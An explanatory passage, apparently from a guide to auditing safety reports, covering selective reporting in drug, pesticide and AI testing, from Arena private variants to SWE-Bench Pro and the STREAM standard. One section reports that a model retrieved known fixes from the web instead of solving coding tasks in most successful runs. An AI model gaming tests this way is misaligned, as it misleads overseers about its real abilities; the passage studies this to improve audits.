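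Merck had reported the three cases to FDA, and the agency's public documents from early 2001 included them. A reader who compared those documents with the article could have found the discrepancy almost five years before the journal's warning. An auditor should list the cut-off date for each endpoint and ask who chose it, when, and what they knew of the results by then. If the dates differ, the auditor can ask for a recount using the same date for all endpoints.

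### Counting private runs

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Its operator, called LMArena until January 2026 and now called Arena, uses the votes to rate each model. The ratings measure popularity rather than safety, but the site offers an unusually clear view of test runs that a developer chose not to report.

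For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues collected about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 unreleased variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over the whole period. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Developers did not have to publish these variants' scores, so a company could test many and publish only the best. Models can misstate who made them, so the counts may be slightly off. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, and they disclosed this.

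If all the variants are equally good, the bias from publishing the best score is easy to calculate. Suppose each variant has the same true score θ, and the test adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The scores are then θ + σε₁, θ + σε₂ and so on, where each ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The highest of *N* scores is θ plus σ times the largest ε, so its expected value is

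θ + σ*m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the mean of the largest of *N* such draws. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The best of 27 equally good variants should therefore score about two standard errors too high.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model on the Arena twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are the usual 95% margins. Two identical entries would then differ by 12 points on average, so chance could easily explain a gap of 17. The best of 27 such entries would score about 22 points above its true score.

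The calculation is harder when the variants really differ. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of τ, the best measured score should exceed the average variant's true score by

*m*(*N*) × √(σ² + τ²)

but only a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of this gain is real. With σ and τ both at 11 points, the best of 27 would appear 31 points better than the average variant and would really be about 16 points better. The remaining 16 or so points are luck, compared with 22 when the variants are identical. So an auditor who knows only that a company tested 27 variants can't simply subtract two standard errors.

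The researchers' own simulation included real differences, but the paper reports its results inconsistently. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The direction of the effect is clear, but neither figure is reliable enough to quote.

LMArena replied that its policy on testing before release had been public since March 2024, that every developer could submit more models, and that the simulation mistook real differences in quality for bias. The last objection is partly right, since choosing the best candidate is a normal part of developing a model. But that justifies the published score only if people can use the variant that received it. Meta advertised the rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked far lower. LMArena updated its rules and said that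 Meta should have made it clearer that the rated version was specially tuned.

After the paper appeared, LMArena also promised to state openly that developers may test several variants, and to mark a heavily pre-tested model's score as provisional until fresh votes had been collected. Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck, because their errors are unrelated to the developer's reason for choosing that variant. However, they don't correct for a variant tuned to please the Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score permanently, but LMArena answered that it made no sense to show scores for models the public could not try.

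The same bias can make a model look safer. Suppose a developer has 27 checkpoints that each give harmful answers 5% of the time, and tests each one on a different random set of 400 prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the lowest will probably be around 3%. The bias is smaller if every checkpoint answers the same prompts, because an unusually easy set then lowers all the measured rates, not just one. An auditor should ask how many checkpoints the developer tested and whether it retested the chosen one on new prompts.

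### Statistical signs across many studies

When there are dozens of studies on the same question, the pattern of their results may suggest that some are missing. A *funnel plot* shows each study as a point, with the size of its effect on one axis and its precision on the other. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect and large ones should cluster near it, forming a funnel. If researchers have shelved small studies with unwelcome results, one corner of the funnel's wide end will be empty. But small studies may also differ for reasons other than selective reporting, such as higher doses or more sensitive animals. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, advises against testing for a lopsided funnel with fewer than about ten studies.

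Another method counts significant results. A study's *power* is its chance of finding a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Adding up the power of all *n* studies gives the expected number of significant results, *E*. The analyst compares this with the observed number, *O*:

(*O* − *E*)² / *E* + (*O* − *E*)² / (*n* − *E*)

Values above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

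Konstantinos Tsilidis and colleagues applied this test to animal studies of treatments for stroke, Parkinson's disease and other neurological disorders in *Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases* (2013). They used 4,445 comparisons from 160 *meta-analyses*, each of which pools the studies on one question. In each meta-analysis, they took the effect in the most precise study as the true one. On that assumption, they expected 919 significant results but counted 1,719, so the formula gives about 878. Tests for lopsided funnels were positive in 46% of the meta-analyses. Only eight of the 160 found a significant benefit, included more than 500 animals and showed no sign of bias.

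Chance can't explain an excess of significant results that large, and the excess persisted when Tsilidis and colleagues assumed other plausible effect sizes. The test doesn't show what caused it, though. The original researchers may have left studies unpublished, switched endpoints, or tried several analyses and reported only the most favorable one. Tsilidis and colleagues thought selective analysis and selective reporting of outcomes were plausible explanations.

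Those studies looked for benefits, so the bias produced too many significant results. In safety testing, a company that hides harmful findings would produce too few, while academics who publish mainly findings of hazards would produce too many. If both happen in the same literature, the total number of significant results could look normal.

These methods rarely suit a system card, which may report a dozen different tests of a single model, each with its own endpoint and scale. The tests have no shared effect to plot, and an auditor can't calculate their power without knowing the number of tasks and runs. Even with ten comparable tests, each with a 50% chance of showing a dangerous ability, two or fewer positive results would occur by chance 5.5% of the time. At a 5% threshold, the auditor would therefore suspect an omission only if at most one result was positive. Statistical tests could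 become useful if many organisations ran the same safety test on the same models and published every result.

### Missing system cards

Sometimes the whole report is missing. An auditor can find missing reports by listing a developer's releases, including models that appear only in its documentation for programmers, and checking each one for a system card and the card's date.

In 2025, Google and xAI each released a model to users before outsiders could read its safety results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in late August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not at the frontier, though it later posted some of the model's safety scores on a website.

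California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has limited this discretion since January 1, 2026. It requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The largest companies must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. An auditor who finds no report for a model released in 2026 should check whether the law covers it. A developer might still argue that an update is too small to count as a substantial modification.

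Individual tests can disappear too, so it helps to compare each card with the previous one. OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 included tests of how well the model could persuade or manipulate, but its card for o3 two months later covered dangerous abilities only in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had just removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks, but that explanation was in a separate public document. A missing test or card leaves readers without evidence about a risk, but it is not evidence that the model did badly.

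### What outsiders cannot find

Outsiders can find a missing result only if they can access some evidence of it. Mie and Rudén could not have found a study that a company had withheld from both regulators, and Singh and colleagues could not have counted variants that Meta tested only on its own computers. A developer can run a safety test privately hundreds of times, publish one result and leave no public record of the others.

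Comparing two incomplete lists gives a rough estimate of how many studies are missing from both. Mie and Rudén found 26 studies in both the European and American regulators' files and 9 only in the American files. If an auditor found 6 more only in the European files, the estimated number missing from both would be 9 × 6 / 26, or about two. This assumes that a study missing from one regulator's files is no more likely to be missing from the other's. A company that wants to hide an unfavorable study would probably hide it from both regulators, which would make the estimate too low.

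Finding the remaining omitted studies and results requires records from inside the laboratory or company. For pesticides, Mie and Rudén propose that authorities compare the dossiers with the lists of studies, including those stopped early, that Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) inspectors can already obtain from laboratories. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be its logs of test runs and the bills for the computers that ran them.

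## Comparing a report with its protocol and raw records

An auditor who can get a laboratory's or developer's own records can compare the report with the protocol and its amendments, which set out what the testers planned. The auditor can also compare it with the raw records of what they observed, such as sheets of animal weights or logs of a model's answers.

### Matching the report to the plan

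The auditor can start by collecting every version of the protocol and noting when the testers signed it, began the test, learned which animals or patients belonged to which group, and drafted the report. If the testers changed an endpoint before they could see any results, the results can't have influenced the change. A later change may still be sensible, but it needs a reason that doesn't depend on the results.

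The auditor then lists the planned endpoints and analyses. Each entry should give the measurement, the time, the groups compared and the statistical method, because a report could satisfy a vague entry such as "brain size" in many ways. The entry should also record whether the endpoint is *primary*, meaning the testers planned to base their main conclusion on it. The auditor looks for each entry in the report and its appendices, marks it as reported, changed or missing, and adds any endpoint that appears only in the report.

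Most mismatches have at least one innocent explanation, and a dated record can often confirm it or rule it out.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A planned endpoint is missing | It appears under another name or in another paper | Appendices and related publications |
| A primary endpoint has become secondary | The testers changed the plan before seeing results | Signed amendment; date they learned the groups |
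| The report has an unplanned endpoint | A reviewer or regulator asked for it | Correspondence |
| A table has fewer animals or runs than the plan | Samples were damaged or runs crashed | Log of exclusions, with a count for each group |
| The recalculated result differs | The testers rounded or handled repeats differently | Original worksheets or code |

If nobody can supply such a record, the auditor should report the mismatch as unexplained rather than dishonest. An undeclared change can still raise the risk of a false positive, whatever the testers' motive.

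Finally, the auditor should recompute the main result from the raw records, first trying to reproduce the published figure by the testers' own method and only then trying a better one. If the auditor can reproduce the figure only by dropping some of the data, this shows what the testers left out.

### The COMPare project

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared reports with plans for all 67 clinical trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. Only 29 trials had a public protocol dated from before the trial. It used those protocols as the plans, and for the other trials it used their entries in a public registry. It judged the reports against CONSORT, a reporting guideline that lets researchers change endpoints if the paper declares the change.

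The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary endpoints and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 endpoints without declaring them as new, or 5.4 per trial. Of the trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. One missing secondary endpoint was enough to count, and the team chose not to judge whether a discrepancy affected the conclusion, so the 87% is not the share of trials that were misleading. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) left out at least one planned primary endpoint altogether.

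The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of their letters online. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all 31 of theirs.

Editors at *Annals* argued that a trial's original plan can be flawed and that changing it isn't necessarily bad science. That is true, but the change should still be declared. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space for every planned endpoint, but their papers included several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also said that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

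One of the disputes shows why the list of endpoints must include measurement times. In a trial of a hepatitis C drug, the plan was to report how many patients had no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. The journal's editors insisted that this result was in the paper, but they were looking at a figure for the fourth week of treatment.

Auditors make such mistakes too. Goldacre and colleagues put their coding online, and readers' feedback revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies. The true number may be higher, because readers may have missed some.

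### Study 329

COMPare did not examine patients' records, which can reveal a different kind of problem. In Study 329, the drug company SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK) tested the antidepressant paroxetine against an older antidepressant and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents over eight weeks. In 2001 Martin Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company had prepared the drafts, and SmithKline Beecham sent the paper to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents, a use that had no official approval.

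A 2015 re-analysis in the *BMJ* by Joanna Le Noury and colleagues followed the original protocol. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The favourable results in the 2001 paper came from endpoints that were not in the protocol.

The re-analysis also changed the safety findings. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that the researchers obtained case report forms, on which doctors record what happens to each patient, for 34% of the participants. The researchers considered some events suicidal that the original team had classed as "mood lability", and they concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety. An auditor with only the published table of side effects could not have identified these events, because the table listed them under that label without describing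 what had happened to the patient.

Keller and other original authors replied that the trial was not misreported, even by current standards. They said they had added the extra endpoints before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. If so, the results could not have guided their choice. But the protocol required an amendment for any such change, and Le Noury and colleagues reported that nobody had filed one. Even by the original authors' account, paroxetine had failed on both planned primary endpoints.

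The safety findings depend more on judgement. Some of the re-analysts had worked for plaintiffs in lawsuits over antidepressants, and someone who expects a drug to cause suicidal behaviour may see it in an ambiguous note. Reviewers should reclassify such events without knowing which drug each patient took.

### Chlorpyrifos in rats

A dispute over raw data from a study of the insecticide chlorpyrifos was about how the laboratory had stored some of the brains. Dow, the main producer of chlorpyrifos, sponsored the developmental neurotoxicity study in 1997 and 1998. Laboratory staff gave pregnant rats 0.3, 1 or 5 milligrams per kilogram per day until 11 days after birth. The laboratory reported effects on the pups' brains only at 5 milligrams, a dose that also made the mothers ill. It attributed these effects to poor nutrition, arguing that the brain regions had shrunk on average by about as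 much as the whole brain.

Such an average can hide damage to one region. The laboratory measured nine dimensions of the brain, and if one shrank by 10% and the others not at all, the average would fall by only about 1%. For *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides* (2018), Mie, Rudén and Grandjean obtained the raw data under Sweden's freedom of information law and divided the height of the cerebellum, a region important for movement, by brain weight. In the 11-day-old pups, this ratio was 8% to 11% lower than in controls at both 0.3 and 1 milligram, in both sexes. At 5 milligrams the cerebellum was 9% to 14% shorter, but the whole brain was lighter too. If these differences were effects of chlorpyrifos, the study had no NOAEL.

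Mie and colleagues found other problems in the report. The laboratory used lead as a positive control but saw no effect on behaviour, even though lead is known to harm the developing brain. It also used a 2% threshold for statistical significance in most of the report instead of the usual 5%, which makes real effects harder to detect.

The company's side offered an innocent explanation for the small cerebellums in *Letter to the editor regarding "safety of safety evaluation of pesticides"* (Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues, 2019). According to the letter, staff processed the brains of the control and high-dose pups first, and those of the low-dose and middle-dose pups 39 days later. Brain tissue shrinks in preservative, so the brains processed later would have looked smaller than the controls' brains. The letter added that pups at these doses behaved normally, that lead might have worked in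 another chemical form, and that the EPA had suggested the later changes to the statistics. Two of the five signatories worked for Dow companies, which the letter declared only after a correction. The other three worked for the contract laboratory Charles River, including Donald Stump, whose slides describe the IBT fraud.

The delay would explain why the ratio was low in the two middle groups but not at the highest dose. But Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2019), in *Response to Juberg et al*, pointed out that such a delay contradicts the study's description of its methods. They also argued that preservative should shrink the rest of the brain, yet no other region was smaller in the young pups at these doses. In adult females from the middle group, whose brains were documented to have spent longer in preservative, the cerebellum had not shrunk.

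These objections are strong but don't quite settle the matter. An EPA review in 2000 found that another region, the parietal cortex, was smaller in adult females from the same middle group. That could be an effect of chlorpyrifos or of the longer storage. The best evidence would be the laboratory's dated record of when staff processed each brain, which neither letter reproduces. Good Laboratory Practice archives exist to keep this kind of document.

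European regulators largely sided with Mie and colleagues. EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019) reports that all but one of the experts at an April 2019 meeting set the lowest harmful dose at 0.3 milligrams. It does not discuss the 39-day delay. EFSA also cited studies of children and possible damage to DNA, and the latter alone prevented it from setting any safe level. The re-analysis was therefore one of several causes of the outcome. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/18* (2020) ended the chemical's EU approval in January 2020.

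In 2021, the US EPA revoked the limits that allowed chlorpyrifos residues on food, but a court overturned the decision in 2023. In December 2024, the agency proposed to keep the limits for 11 crops and revoke the rest, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Chlorpyrifos*.

### Chlorpyrifos in prisoners

The chlorpyrifos study in people, cited earlier for selective reporting, also contained a simpler discrepancy. Frederick Coulston's team at Albany Medical College ran it for Dow in 1971 on 16 prisoners in New York State. Four men took a placebo, and three groups of four took 0.014, 0.03 or 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per day. The team measured a blood plasma enzyme that chlorpyrifos suppresses. A Dow statistician found a significant fall in the enzyme only at the highest dose, so the report gave 0.03 as the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL).

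Sheppard, McGrew and Fenske repeated this analysis by the original method in *Flawed analysis of an intentional human dosing study*. For the 0.03 group, they could reproduce the published result only by leaving out the second of two days of measurements taken before dosing. This removed eight values, one for each of the four dosed men and four controls. When the eight values were included, the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance fell from 12% to 1.2%. The NOAEL should therefore have been 0.014, and any safety limit calculated from it would have been less than half as high. A more modern method suggested an effect even at 0.014.

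The groups started on different dates, and the statistical methods of 1972 needed measurements from matching days, so the statistician had some reason to rearrange the data. But the different dates don't explain why the analysis kept both early days for the other two doses. Sheppard and colleagues call the omission a form of data falsification. The calculation shows that the statistician left the values out and that this changed the conclusion, but it can't show the reason for the omission.

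A careful reader could have suspected a problem without the raw data. The original report said that enzyme activity in the 0.03 group had fallen to an average of 70% of its starting level by the end. An international panel that reviewed the report in 1972 took 0.014 as the NOAEL. In 1984 an EPA reviewer called the result at 0.03 "equivocal", but less than a week later proposed that the agency adopt 0.03 as the NOAEL. The EPA relied on that figure until 1999, while allowing chlorpyrifos in flea treatments and indoor sprays. After the agency set up an independent board to examine human studies, Dow asked that the board not review this one, according to the University of Washington's *Reassessing chlorpyrifos and children's health*.

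### Transcripts and scoring logs

In an AI test, the main raw records are transcripts of what the model read, wrote and ran, and scoring logs of the checks each answer passed or failed. These records show how the model got its score. A task may be marked as failed because of a wrong answer, a refusal, a crash or a faulty check that rejected a correct answer. It may be marked as passed because the model had the skill, copied an answer or faced a check that was too easy. Replacing the grader, as discussed earlier, won't help if the task itself is broken.

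In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. A model must change the software so that it passes tests the model can't see. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. It didn't review the other 445 tasks as closely, so some of those may be broken too.

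The faults can lower or raise a score. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so a correct solution fails. Others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

In OpenAI's figures, the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, but the best model passed 587 (80.3%), so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers chose weak tests more often than any other fault in only about 69 tasks, so weak tests alone probably don't explain all these passes. One possible explanation is that models had seen the original programmers' solutions.

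For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), Jain had an AI agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro, without telling the agent which runs had passed. The agent judged that the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful runs. The model usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's stored history of changes. In a task from a related benchmark, the model tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, found that the installed program no longer had it, inferred that somebody had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix.

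These results come from Jain's company, Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model, Composer 2.5, and its own private benchmark. Jain also gives no error rate for the agent that read the transcripts. However, Cursor would have little reason to invent a result unfavorable to its own model, and Composer's score fell more than any other model's in the comparison, from 74.7% to 54.0%, when Cursor reran the tests with the project history removed and internet access restricted.

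Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% in the same rerun. It would have dropped to about 32% if the model had failed all the tasks it had looked up, so the model could apparently solve most of them by itself. The restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web, which might account for some of the fall. But the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, which suggests that blocking those uses had little effect on scores. An auditor should therefore use transcripts to find the problem and a rerun to measure how much it changes the score.

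In a hacking test, a model might find a published solution to a practice task. Its score would then overstate its ability to break into a system that nobody has written about.

### A sampling plan

An auditor rarely has time to check every record. The records that could reverse the conclusion deserve a full check, including every exclusion, every death and every value behind the main result. For the rest, the auditor can take a random sample, whose size follows from the earlier formula for harms that a group of animals could miss. If a share *p* of the records are wrong, a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them requires

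*n* = log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*)

records, rounded up. If the auditor recognises only four in five of the wrong records, *p* in this formula becomes 0.8*p*.

| Share of records that are wrong | Sample if the auditor recognises every error | Sample if the auditor misses one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |

If three of 59 sampled records are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is about 5%, but it could plausibly be as high as 13%. The auditor should then enlarge the sample and look for a common cause, because correcting only those three records would leave any errors in the unsampled records.

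An auditor of an AI test could reasonably draw 59 passed tasks and 59 failed ones and read one transcript from each task. Separate samples are useful because wrongly failed tasks understate a dangerous ability and wrongly passed ones overstate it. When the auditor is looking for broken tasks, several runs of one task shouldn't count as separate records, since they share the same fault. At 20 minutes per transcript, the work would take about 40 hours. If 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, someone who carefully examined just nine at random would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one broken task.

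The auditor also has to sample both from the report and from the records. Tracing reported figures back to the records can expose altered or invented values, but it cannot find values that the report left out. To find those, the auditor must pick values from the records and look for them in the analysis. In the prisoner study, the comparison for the 0.03 group should have used 80 measurements, but eight were missing. An auditor who picked 10 of the 80 at random from the original records would have had a 67% chance of choosing at least one of the missing values, and picking 24 would have raised the chance to 95%. With so few measurements, it would be safer to check all 80.

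## Writing a disclosure that others can check

Few readers of a safety report can get the protocol or raw records, so the report must include enough detail for them to judge the result.

### Interpreting a test and repeating it

A competent outsider needs less information to interpret a test of a chemical or an AI system than to repeat it. For example, someone who reads a 90-day rat study can judge its NOAEL from the strain, the doses, the group sizes and the purity of the substance. To repeat the study, they would also need some of the same batch and the laboratory's instructions for mixing it into the feed.

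| Part of the test | Needed to interpret an AI test | Also needed to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, active safeguards and differences from the released model | Access to that version |
| Tasks | Number, type, source and a typical example | The full set |
| Effort | Token budget, attempts, tools and a summary of the prompts | Exact prompts, scaffold code and randomness settings |
| Scoring | Type of grader, its error rates and the treatment of unreadable answers | The grader itself and its full instructions |
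| Results | Score, uncertainty, number of runs and a comparison, such as an expert's score | Score on each task, to compare with the new run |

If a report lacks only the details in the right-hand column, readers can work out what the result means but have to trust that it is accurate. Public reports on dangerous abilities will often have to leave those details out, because the test questions may be hazardous and outsiders may never get access to the version tested.

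### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat (3 criteria) | The danger and type of attacker the test concerns; the scores that would show the ability to be present or absent; a sample question and answer |
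| Test and grading (9) | The number of tasks; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. For a model grader: which model, its instructions and any comparison with other graders |
| Elicitation (3) | The exact versions tested; the safeguards that were on and any attempts to get past them; the prompts, tools and limits |
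| Performance (3) | Average or best scores; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison (5) | For a human comparison: who took part, how they scored and under what conditions. Otherwise: why there is none, and what readers can use instead |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; the results that would have changed it; expected progress in the next few months; the time staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements |

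A test doesn't have to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives to each other. Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. The minimum for the model version criterion is to state which versions the testers used and whether any was identical to the released one. If they tested only earlier versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how those versions' abilities differ from the released model's.

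The information has to be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human comparison that appears only in another paper. A badly designed test can still get full marks if readers can see its flaws from the report.

The first version of STREAM also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It does not cover trials in which people attempt laboratory work with a model's help. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A company could therefore get a perfect STREAM score while more than half of its evidence goes unexamined.

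### How three reports from 2025 scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three because the reports were among the most detailed available. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to fit it.

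Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 8 were fully met by at least one report and 16 were at least partly met. No report met the other seven even partly. For example, none gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led to a different conclusion about risk. The reports met fewer criteria for individual tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biological questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

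Some omissions made the results hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level on the other three. On one of these, a virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors Gemini.

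The same virology test shows how the answer format can hide differences between models. When OpenAI asked models to pick one correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked both models to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier format had apparently hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill, although the two versions also had slightly different questions. OpenAI stated its answer format, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so OpenAI could hardly have reported departing from it.

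Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that other people could reasonably score some items differently. They reduced this problem by discussing disagreements as a group and sending their results to the companies for comment.

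### Reports from 2026

In July 2026 a panel of seven experts graded nine developers for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four an F. These grades can't show whether reporting has improved since 2025, because they depend partly on which tests a company ran and how much outside testing it allowed. A company could get a low grade for a clear report on too few tests.

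OpenAI's 2026 card, *GPT-5.5 Instant*, contains some of the detail that STREAM calls for. It marks with asterisks the safety scores that changed significantly from the previous model's, and it names the statistical test used. It also explains that OpenAI merged two categories and renamed a third. Without that note, someone comparing it with the previous card might have thought that a test had disappeared.

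The number of conversations in each category matters too. The extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.943 and has no asterisk, while the sexual content score fell slightly less, from 0.857 to 0.806, and has one. This is probably because the extremism test was small. An older model scored 0.981 on it, and the smallest set that could produce both 0.943 and 0.981 has 53 conversations. In a set of that size, the newer model would have failed three conversations that its predecessor passed. If the models were equally safe, three such changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. An auditor can sometimes work out a sample size from rounded scores this way, but it is much easier if the developer reports it.

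### Unreported runs and pre-release versions

STREAM only partly deals with unreported runs. For full credit, a developer must give the number of runs behind the published statistics. A company that made ten runs and published the average of the five lowest scores could truthfully write "five runs". If the scores are normally distributed, that average would be about 0.74 standard deviations too low. STREAM also asks developers to report the results of major variations, such as different safeguards or tools, or to state that none were tried. This should reveal some hidden tests, but not repeated runs of the same test.

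The 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is stronger on this point. Evaluators should record every setting they tried and discarded, with the reason, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. They should also adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another set they haven't looked at. An auditor could use the records and logs to count the private runs. But the guidance is mainly about what evaluators should keep, so outsiders may never see them.

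The Canadian government's advice, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is broader and less exact. It recommends reporting the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. It doesn't mention unreported runs, but it explains why a score needs a margin of error. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score from 74% to 89% on similar questions.

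Ordinary reporting of AI results falls far short of this advice. In Evaluation Cards, a database that Reuel and colleagues built from published AI results, 96.5% of records lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, usually the token limit or the randomness setting. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none. The software that collected the results may have missed some settings that were disclosed in long reports.

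Evaluation Cards is designed to leave out pilot runs and other decisions that testers don't normally publish, so it can't reveal unreported runs. It can also hide differences between versions of a model. Its software groups compressed copies of a model with the original, although it keeps the name that the source used. In one case, two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on the same benchmark for "Llama 3.2". That name covers models of several sizes, so they may have tested different ones.

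STREAM has the clearest rule on pre-release versions, and developers can follow it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. Outside testers often have to test earlier versions. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the high scores come from a "representative launch candidate" tested with OpenAI's biological content filters off. Readers of such a report should look for what changed between the candidate and the released version.

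A developer could supply most of the missing information on both points in two sentences: "We completed 14 runs of this test on three versions of the model, and the appendix lists every run. Only the last four runs used the version we released."

### Legal duties to disclose

Pesticide companies face the strictest legal disclosure requirement, since they must give EU regulators every study they performed or justify leaving one out. They don't always comply, as the missing brain studies show.

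For AI, the closest equivalent is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the Code requires tests to have internal validity (the result is correct for the test conditions), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility (other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions). The appendix also requires enough elicitation to match what realistic attackers could do.

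Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office. They must include all the test results relevant to the model's *systemic risks*, which are risks of large-scale harm, explain how testers elicited and scored the model, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. By the sampling formula given earlier, five samples have a 95% chance of including a faulty record only if at least 45% of the records are faulty. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should for any important test.

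Signatories could use the word "relevant" to defend omissions, as Syngenta did for the pesticide studies it left out. The public also sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

California's SB 53, now in force, requires the largest developers to say in their transparency reports how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. They must also send a risk assessment to the state's emergency office every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the law doesn't list which test settings developers must disclose, so a company could comply without giving a token budget or the number of attempts.

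New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, when developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

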